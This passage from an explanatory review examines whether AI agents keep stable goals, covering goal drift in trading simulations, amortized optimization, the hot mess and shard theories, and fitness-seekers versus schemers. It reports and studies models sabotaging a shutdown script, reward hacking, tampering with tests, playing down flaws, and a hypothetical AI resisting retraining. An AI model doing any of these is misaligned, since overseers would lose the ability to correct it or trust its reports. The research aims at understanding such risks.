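| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models could do better work when told to, but their work was not detectably better when it would lead to an outcome they preferred. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The researchers let the models reason only on the essay task, where it didn't help.

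The models did poorer work when the promised outcomes were harmful, which shows that promised consequences can affect the work. However, developers had probably trained the models to oppose the causes the researchers chose, so the poorer work may be a mild form of refusal. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, in which case a real preference would give them no reason to try harder.

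Effort is only one kind of behavior that preferences might affect. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated preferences with choices in three games that set a player's own payoff against other interests. Without an assigned persona, models favored their own payoff more in the games than their stated preferences predicted. Choices in one game still helped predict choices in another.

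Fitted utilities thus predict answers to similar questions very well, advice to some extent, and effort hardly at all. A learned mapping from descriptions of outcomes to judgments could produce this pattern, because it could rank outcomes accurately without affecting how the model does other work.

### Keeping an assigned goal under pressure

An agent usually gets its goal from a prompt, so another question is whether it keeps following that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. They had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, set the agent's goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in.

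At each step, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell stocks. It also received messages that favored the other goal, such as emails from unhappy investors, but never a direct order to switch. The drift score was how much the share of available money the agent put into suitable stocks fell under pressure. If the agent put 80% into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

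When the prompt simply stated a goal of maximizing profits, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A firmer prompt, with profit as the agent's only goal and an instruction to ignore emissions, significantly reduced drift in every model.

In the harder test, the agent had to seek profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. All four models were generally worse at selling unsuitable stocks than at avoiding new ones.

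### Why a long history can override an instruction

The agents' distance from the instruction in the text could not alone explain their drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long run of one repeated token, drift was usually much lower.

They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their past responses. But an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, so its drift score rises without any change of goal. Most of the correlations with the original results were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

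A long history of actions could outweigh an instruction. Suppose an agent has been following a temporary instruction to seek profits, and the system prompt counts as 1,000 to 1 evidence that it should now cut emissions. Each past profit-seeking step counts as 1.2 to 1 evidence that it should keep seeking profits. After 32 steps, the history counts for about 340 to 1, so the agent switches to cutting emissions. After 64 steps, it counts for about 117,000 to 1, so the agent goes on seeking profits. The mistake is to count each step as separate evidence. All the steps followed from the same temporary instruction, so they give no new information about what to do once that instruction expires.

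### Newer agents and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of them drifted noticeably in 30 steps.

The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Models with reasoning were generally less affected, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a long version of the temporary-goal test, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered every time after taking over. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

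Some of this drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini did not fully follow the goal until the prompt specified that the budget included stocks it already held. This ambiguity can't explain the failure to sell in the longer test, because that test's prompt already included the rule.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions after 15 steps, without telling the agent. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profits, while Sonnet with reasoning usually switched. The failures resemble habitual goal selection in people. However, the agent's earlier actions now conflicted with its system prompt and nobody had objected to them, so it could have inferred that pursuing profits was still acceptable.

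Outside these simulations, drift often involves a subtask displacing the main goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching a topic after finding what they need, and verification agents that reject correct work because they require certainty. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, cites tests in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but less than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history. The main failures were losing track of the objective and repeating unproductive actions, even though the information the agents needed was still available.

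An agent can also lose the instruction altogether. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, warns that compressing an agent's history can silently erase information. An agent without the instruction may act as if its goal had changed, but restoring the text should fix the problem.

### Longer tasks in late 2026

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than the trading simulations. The best public models complete half of METR's tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours, which would be unlikely if agents usually lost sight of their goals. But this figure doesn't show how many of the failures came from goal drift, or how agents would respond if their goals changed partway through.

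The models that Epoch AI tested on research tasks relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. This weakness differs from goal drift, because an agent can keep its goal throughout a task and still stick with the first approach it thought of.

A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for the company's models and 70.3% with the standard one. So if an agent pursues a goal in only one of two settings, researchers need to check that it was able to pursue the goal in both.

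### Telling the possible causes apart

Five explanations for a change between contexts require different tests. The table applies when the model is equally capable in both contexts and has access to all its instructions.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Add a neutral option, then make one of the choices slightly better | The model first chooses neutral, then picks the better choice in every context |
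| Ambiguous prompt | Spell out the intended meaning | The change disappears |
| Imitation of different writers | Measure how the people who write in each context actually differ | The model's answers differ in the same direction and by a similar amount |
| Legitimate change of role | Vary the role and the irrelevant surroundings separately | Answers change with the role only |
| Cached response | Train copies of a model on different mixes of questions, then give them the same new questions | Answers depend on the mix, with most errors on combinations rare in training |

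Unclear instructions can make a model appear to have a dangerous goal, such as self-preservation. Graham and colleagues describe a study in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of problems. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the models largely stopped resisting.

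Imitation is harder to isolate, because a model may give a human-like answer by copying people or by reasoning as they do. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a design that could help separate the two. Models were told about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one condition, they also read that people preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this choice doesn't suggest that people like Tanas better. A model that favored Tanas afterwards would be copying the reported choice without understanding it.

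Imitation and caching can also overlap. A model that learned from both journalists and Reddit users may have stored different answers for news articles and Reddit posts. This difference is accurate imitation when the user wants a realistic Reddit post, but it is inconsistency across contexts when the user wants advice on how to spend money and the format of the request is irrelevant.

Ambiguity and role are unlikely to explain the failures on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, because the model had the same task throughout and usually recognized the better version. Near-indifference, conflicting training text and cached responses all remain possible explanations. For the results on Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks, role and imitation are at least as plausible as caching.

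None of these studies controlled what the models had learned, which the test for caching requires. Researchers could train a model on investment choices presented in emails and spreadsheets, with the same correct rule in both. In the emails, returns would vary widely and risks would hardly vary, and in the spreadsheets the reverse would be true. If the model then ranked the same two portfolios differently in the two formats, the cause would very likely be a cached response, since the role and instructions would be the same. Adding training examples in which both risk and return varied widely would show whether better coverage removed the difference.

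Researchers could test for cached goals by adapting the devaluation experiments on rats. They would train one agent at length and another briefly to obtain a result, tell both that the result no longer has any value, and see which still pursues it. If the heavily trained agent continued in familiar settings but stopped in unfamiliar ones, that would be evidence of a habit rather than a stable goal. Menon and colleagues came close to this test when they changed the agent's system prompt, but the competing behavior came from the agent's recent history rather than its training.

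## Arguments about whether amortized systems become coherent goal-seekers

Until researchers run tests like these, forecasts about whether AI systems will pursue stable goals rest largely on argument. The classic fear is that a system will skillfully pursue one mistaken goal in every situation. A system that relies on cached responses might fail in other ways.

### Searching at the moment of choice or learning in advance

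In 2022 Beren Millidge, one of the researchers behind hybrid predictive coding, argued that discussions of AI safety often confuse two kinds of optimization. A direct optimizer searches for the best action when it has to choose, while an amortized optimizer applies a mapping it learned earlier. A chess program that searches is a direct optimizer, and the searchless chess transformer is an amortized one.

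Suppose a cleaning robot's score is the amount of clean floor its camera sees. A planner with little computing power considers only short plans, and the best of them is to sweep. With more computing power, it also considers longer plans and finds that hanging a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera scores higher. Someone who had watched the robot sweep for years would not have predicted this. An amortized system trained on recordings of people sweeping would keep sweeping, because none of the recordings show the trick.

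Millidge argued that with unlimited computing, the planner would find the best possible action, while the mapping would only become the best summary of its training data. In his example, someone asks a model trained on internet text for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI. The training text contains people's guesses about such a book, but not the book itself, so better training produces more realistic guesses.

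He concluded that amortized systems are probably much safer. Their behavior in new situations should stay close to their past behavior, and their abilities should improve gradually as they get more data. Developers could also shape them through the choice of data, whereas with a powerful planner everything depends on the objective.

This conclusion depends on the quality of the training data, which search can shape. If the robot learned by trial and error on the same camera score, it might block the camera by accident, and training would then make this a habit. Critics pointed out that removing every such episode from the data could be as hard as removing bad plans from a search.

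Language models can learn tricks in a similar way. Suppose a network that scores answers has a flaw, and one answer in 1,000 exploits it and gets the top score. A developer who draws ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will get an exploit 1% of the time, or 63% of the time with 1,000 draws. A model that learns to imitate the answers selected from 1,000 draws perfectly will then produce the exploit 63% of the time in a single pass, without searching. The model has stayed close to its training data, as Millidge expected, but that data came from a search.

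Millidge also hoped that developers could predict how well larger models generalize, since error falls smoothly as models grow. But those trends mostly describe familiar kinds of data. The drilling example showed that training data may not determine the answer to an unfamiliar query.

Another reply is that training can produce a mapping that itself performs search, which AI safety researchers call a mesa-optimizer. Millidge raised this possibility, but thought powerful search would be difficult within one pass because the number of layers is fixed. Researchers have since found look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks, which shows that some planning is possible within this limit. Millidge also noted that search could develop across many passes if a model reads back its own output, as reasoning models now routinely do.

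Planners have limits too. If each predicted step is right 98% of the time, a 50-step plan has only a 36% chance of going as predicted. Planners in the real world therefore look a short way ahead, act, observe and plan again. They usually also need a learned model of the world, which can be wrong about unfamiliar situations. Millidge expected advanced AI to combine both kinds of optimization, relying mostly on amortization. Judging whether a system is safe therefore requires knowing what its training rewarded and how much search it can do when it acts, not just that it is called "amortized".

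### The hot mess theory

In a March 2023 essay, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubted that a very intelligent system would consistently pursue any one goal, as the classic fear about AI assumes. People are cleverer than other animals, yet their goals change and they often undermine their own plans. Language models that behaved unexpectedly almost never seemed to have a clear goal of their own, and their behavior depended on small details of the prompt. He conjectured that more intelligent entities generally behave less coherently.

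Sohl-Dickstein tested this on 14 people he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the 60 entities by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence; one person both listed and ranked entities. The coherence question asked, among other things, how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behavior. He did not tell the judges his hypothesis.

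Within each category, the judges tended to rank the more intelligent entities as less coherent. They also ranked AI models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

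He inferred that misaligned AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman skill. An incoherent system would also give more warning, because it would make visible mistakes throughout its development, whereas a coherent system with the wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests.

Critics objected that the judges may have ranked simplicity rather than coherence. A thermostat is easy to describe as pursuing a temperature, but it will run the heating all day with a window open and do nothing to close it. One critic imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree's ordinary behavior fits the goal of growing, but it would never pull the lever, however dry it got. Intelligent entities also act in more kinds of situations, so judges have more chances to see them behave in ways that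 seem inconsistent.

The choice of institutions could produce the result by itself. Even if intelligence and coherence are unrelated, institutions that lack both may fail before anyone hears of them. All the unintelligent survivors would then be coherent, but only some of the intelligent ones would be. In a list of well-known institutions, the intelligent ones would therefore be less coherent on average.

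Even if the trend is real, it may not be reassuring. Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* called the essay's arguments reasonable but too weak to support its conclusions. Other critics proposed asking how much a system influences its surroundings. People are messy agents, but they build roads and helicopters, which would not appear by chance. Sohl-Dickstein himself accepted that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 and a share of 80% scores 8, while a much messier agent with a capability of 100 and a share of 30% scores 30, nearly four times as much.

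Anthropic presents the 2026 study of error-incoherence as building on this essay, and Hägele and colleagues also predict accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. But neither the survey nor the study directly tested whether an agent keeps a goal when its situation changes. The survey recorded people's impressions, and the study measured how much repeated answers varied.

### Many values with different triggers

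Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner introduced in 2022, describes how training could produce untidy values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts because it led to reward in similar ones before. If a baby has enjoyed juice from a bottle, seeing the bottle makes the baby more likely to reach for it. Another shard may draw the baby toward an interesting adult, and the baby may switch between the two. On this view, reward shapes what an agent values, but the agent need not value reward itself.

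Shards resemble cached values, except that they can also affect which plans an agent considers. *Shard Theory*, an overview page, adds that shards in large networks may be sophisticated enough to model as negotiating with one another, which might explain why people act against their better judgment. The theory is hard to test because it has no precise definition of a shard and no standard way to find one in a network. Turner later reported evidence of several context-dependent influences in a network trained to solve mazes.

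If values start out this way, they might not stay so. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, tells a speculative story about an AI trained with rewards for approaching diamonds. It ends up with separate shards for acquiring diamonds, seeing them, playing games, gaining power and winning human approval. He describes the next stages roughly as follows:

1. **Self-prediction.** The AI learns to predict its own behavior, which requires knowing what triggers each shard. Someone who craves pretzels only when a bag is nearby has to know this to predict whether they will walk past one.
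2. **Protection.** The AI sees that further training could change its values. Plans that allow this would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids them.
3. **Bargaining.** The AI notices that its shards get in each other's way. For instance, it goes to look at some nearby diamonds and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it had acquired those first, it could have had both. It therefore changes itself to stop making such mistakes.

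Turner calls the last stage a "values handshake", which ends with one utility function that applies in every context. Soares (2022), in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, objected that he saw no argument that reflection would settle on diamonds in particular, since many of the AI's shards concern other things. Turner replied that the stages of protection and bargaining supply the argument. He also added a note to his story that he was not trying to produce a pure diamond maximizer, which he thinks would be extremely hard.

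The bargaining argument explains why an agent would stop wasting opportunities, but it doesn't determine what the agent will value afterwards. Suppose the agent has to choose between ten diamonds and winning a game. If it values a win at five diamonds, it takes the diamonds, and if it values a win at fifty, it plays the game. Its choices are coherent at either rate, as long as it uses the same rate everywhere. A trader could exploit it only if it used both.

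The settlement may also depend on context, because in Turner's story only the shards active at the time take part in the handshake. An AI that reflects during a game might reach a different settlement from one that reflects in a diamond mine, and then protect that settlement from change. Some shards may also be simple reactions to a stimulus, which don't specify a preference and could develop into several different preferences.

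Reflection also takes computation, and Turner has written that an agent of this kind would not use a lot of it on strange situations it doesn't expect to meet. Contradictions would then persist longest in rare contexts, for the same reason that a limited recognition model is least accurate on rare queries.

### Why training might remove inconsistency

Training could produce consistent goals long before an AI reflects on its values. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) starts from the principle that when training rewards a behavior, whatever caused that behavior gains influence over how the AI acts. An agent that works against itself gets less reward, so training should favor agents that don't. Companies also have commercial reasons to choose models that finish the tasks they start.

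The pressure toward coherence is strongest on long tasks. If a task takes 1,000 steps and any lapse from the goal ruins it, an agent that succeeds half the time can lapse only about once in 1,400 steps. Agents that complete half of METR's day-long tasks must either rarely lapse or catch their lapses and recover. But this shows consistency only within a task. An agent could earn full reward by maximizing profits in one task and minimizing emissions in the next, as instructed.

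Varied training also pushes an AI toward a general motive to score well. When the AI meets a new kind of task, it has no habit specific to that task, but it may still be able to work out what would score well. Success then strengthens the general motive. Suppose each success strengthens the task's own habit by 1 unit and the general motive by 0.1. After 1,000 successes, the general motive has a strength of 100. Each habit has a strength of only 1 if the successes were spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, but 200 if they were spread evenly over five.

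The strength of this pressure therefore depends on how varied the rewards are. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers it highly plausible that developers use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one motive for each would be enough. It also cites an Anthropic experiment that produced a model with this kind of split. When writing code, the model pursued reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the intended task, but it behaved well in chat. If hacks increased reward only in coding, neither habit would reduce the model's reward, so training would create no pressure to remove the difference.

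A third pressure toward coherence comes from training a model on the results of its own deliberation, as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from search. In the drilling example, one step of reasoning moved the two offices' answers from 12% and 88% to 27% and 73%. If developers train the mapping to give those answers immediately, the next reasoning step starts from there and reaches 38% and 62%. Repeated rounds could remove almost all the contradiction, even if the system can run only one step per query.

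This is probably the best argument that amortized systems will become coherent, because it explains how limited reasoning can produce a lasting improvement. But it requires each reasoning step to correct the error. If the reasoning relies on the same faulty judgment, training makes that judgment quicker but no more accurate. In the census study, more reasoning made a model's population estimates more repeatable without making them add up, so training on those estimates would probably have preserved the contradiction. Training also improves only the answers to queries that developers include and to others the model generalizes to from them.

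An agent could make up for an inconsistent mapping by keeping its goal in a file and rereading it before each decision, much as a company's rules help people with different aims work toward the same end. But the agent has to interpret the file the same way each time and give it more weight than its recent history. Several agents in Menon and colleagues' tests failed to do so, even though their instructions were still in the prompt. The file would also preserve a mistaken goal.

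Training on rewards removes inconsistency only where inconsistency lowers the reward. An agent that values honesty in one setting and flattery in another loses no reward if users in each setting give high ratings. To remove the difference, developers would have to ask the same question in both settings, compare the answers and penalize any conflict, as Buchanan and Foster did when they trained a model to ignore the order of two portfolios.

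### What could go wrong under each view

Training could make a system consistent and still give it the wrong goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes three kinds of system whose motives could earn the highest reward. A fitness-seeker aims at reward or something closely tied to being selected, such as being deployed. A schemer has some long-term goal and behaves well in training to gain the power to pursue it. A kludge has a patchwork of motives that together happen to score well. Each would be dangerous in a different way, as would a system with no consistent motive.

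| If this view is right | The main danger would be | Researchers should observe |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mappings stay close to their training data | Familiar behavior in situations where it does harm | Errors that grow as situations become less familiar and resemble behavior from training |
| More intelligent systems are less coherent | Accidents | Different kinds of harm when the same task is repeated, with no goal that predicts them |
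| Values remain a patchwork | A harmful goal pursued only in some contexts, perhaps skillfully | Harm that recurs in one setting and stops when irrelevant features of the setting change |
| Training produces fitness-seekers | Work that looks good only where someone can check it | Rapid changes across many tasks when developers announce a new scoring rule |
| Training or reflection produces a stable long-term goal | Deliberate pursuit of an unintended outcome, including deception | Different routes to the same outcome in many contexts, even at the cost of reward |

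Good behavior in training is consistent with most of these views. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out that the best fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges would all behave the same way wherever training selects for that behavior. To tell them apart, researchers need situations in which their motives lead to different choices.

One proposed test is to credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A pure reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that developers would respond by retraining it. A system that wants to be deployed would decline so as not to attract attention, and a schemer probably would too. A system with the values its developers intended would also decline, so accepting the offer is much more informative than declining it. A kludge might accept in a coding task and decline in a conversation.

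Current models give some support to more than one view. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes AIs that write the expected test results into their programs, train on test data and play down problems in their work. It calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent" but says it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. The sloppiest work tends to be the hardest to check, which could be due to fitness-seeking, but would also happen if the models were trying their best and had received little useful feedback on such work. Announcing a new scoring rule could help distinguish these explanations, because a fitness-seeker should improve at once if it has the ability, while a model that lacks the skill would need more training.

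Fitness-seeking would also be an unusual kind of coherence. Each running copy of a reward-seeking model would pursue only the reward for its own current task, so one copy might readily report another's misconduct if rewarded for it. Although the copies would have the same kind of motive, they would not share a goal, which should make it harder for them to act together against their developers.

Redwood Research warns that while models are in use, one copy might take up an ambitious goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass it to others through shared memory. It cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" as an example of a trait that spread this way. The group of copies could then pursue one goal persistently even if the underlying model was a patchwork of heuristics. Tests before deployment would miss this, but developers could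 check for it later by clearing the shared memory and giving the copies the same tasks again. If the goal disappeared, it was in the memory and not in the model's parameters.
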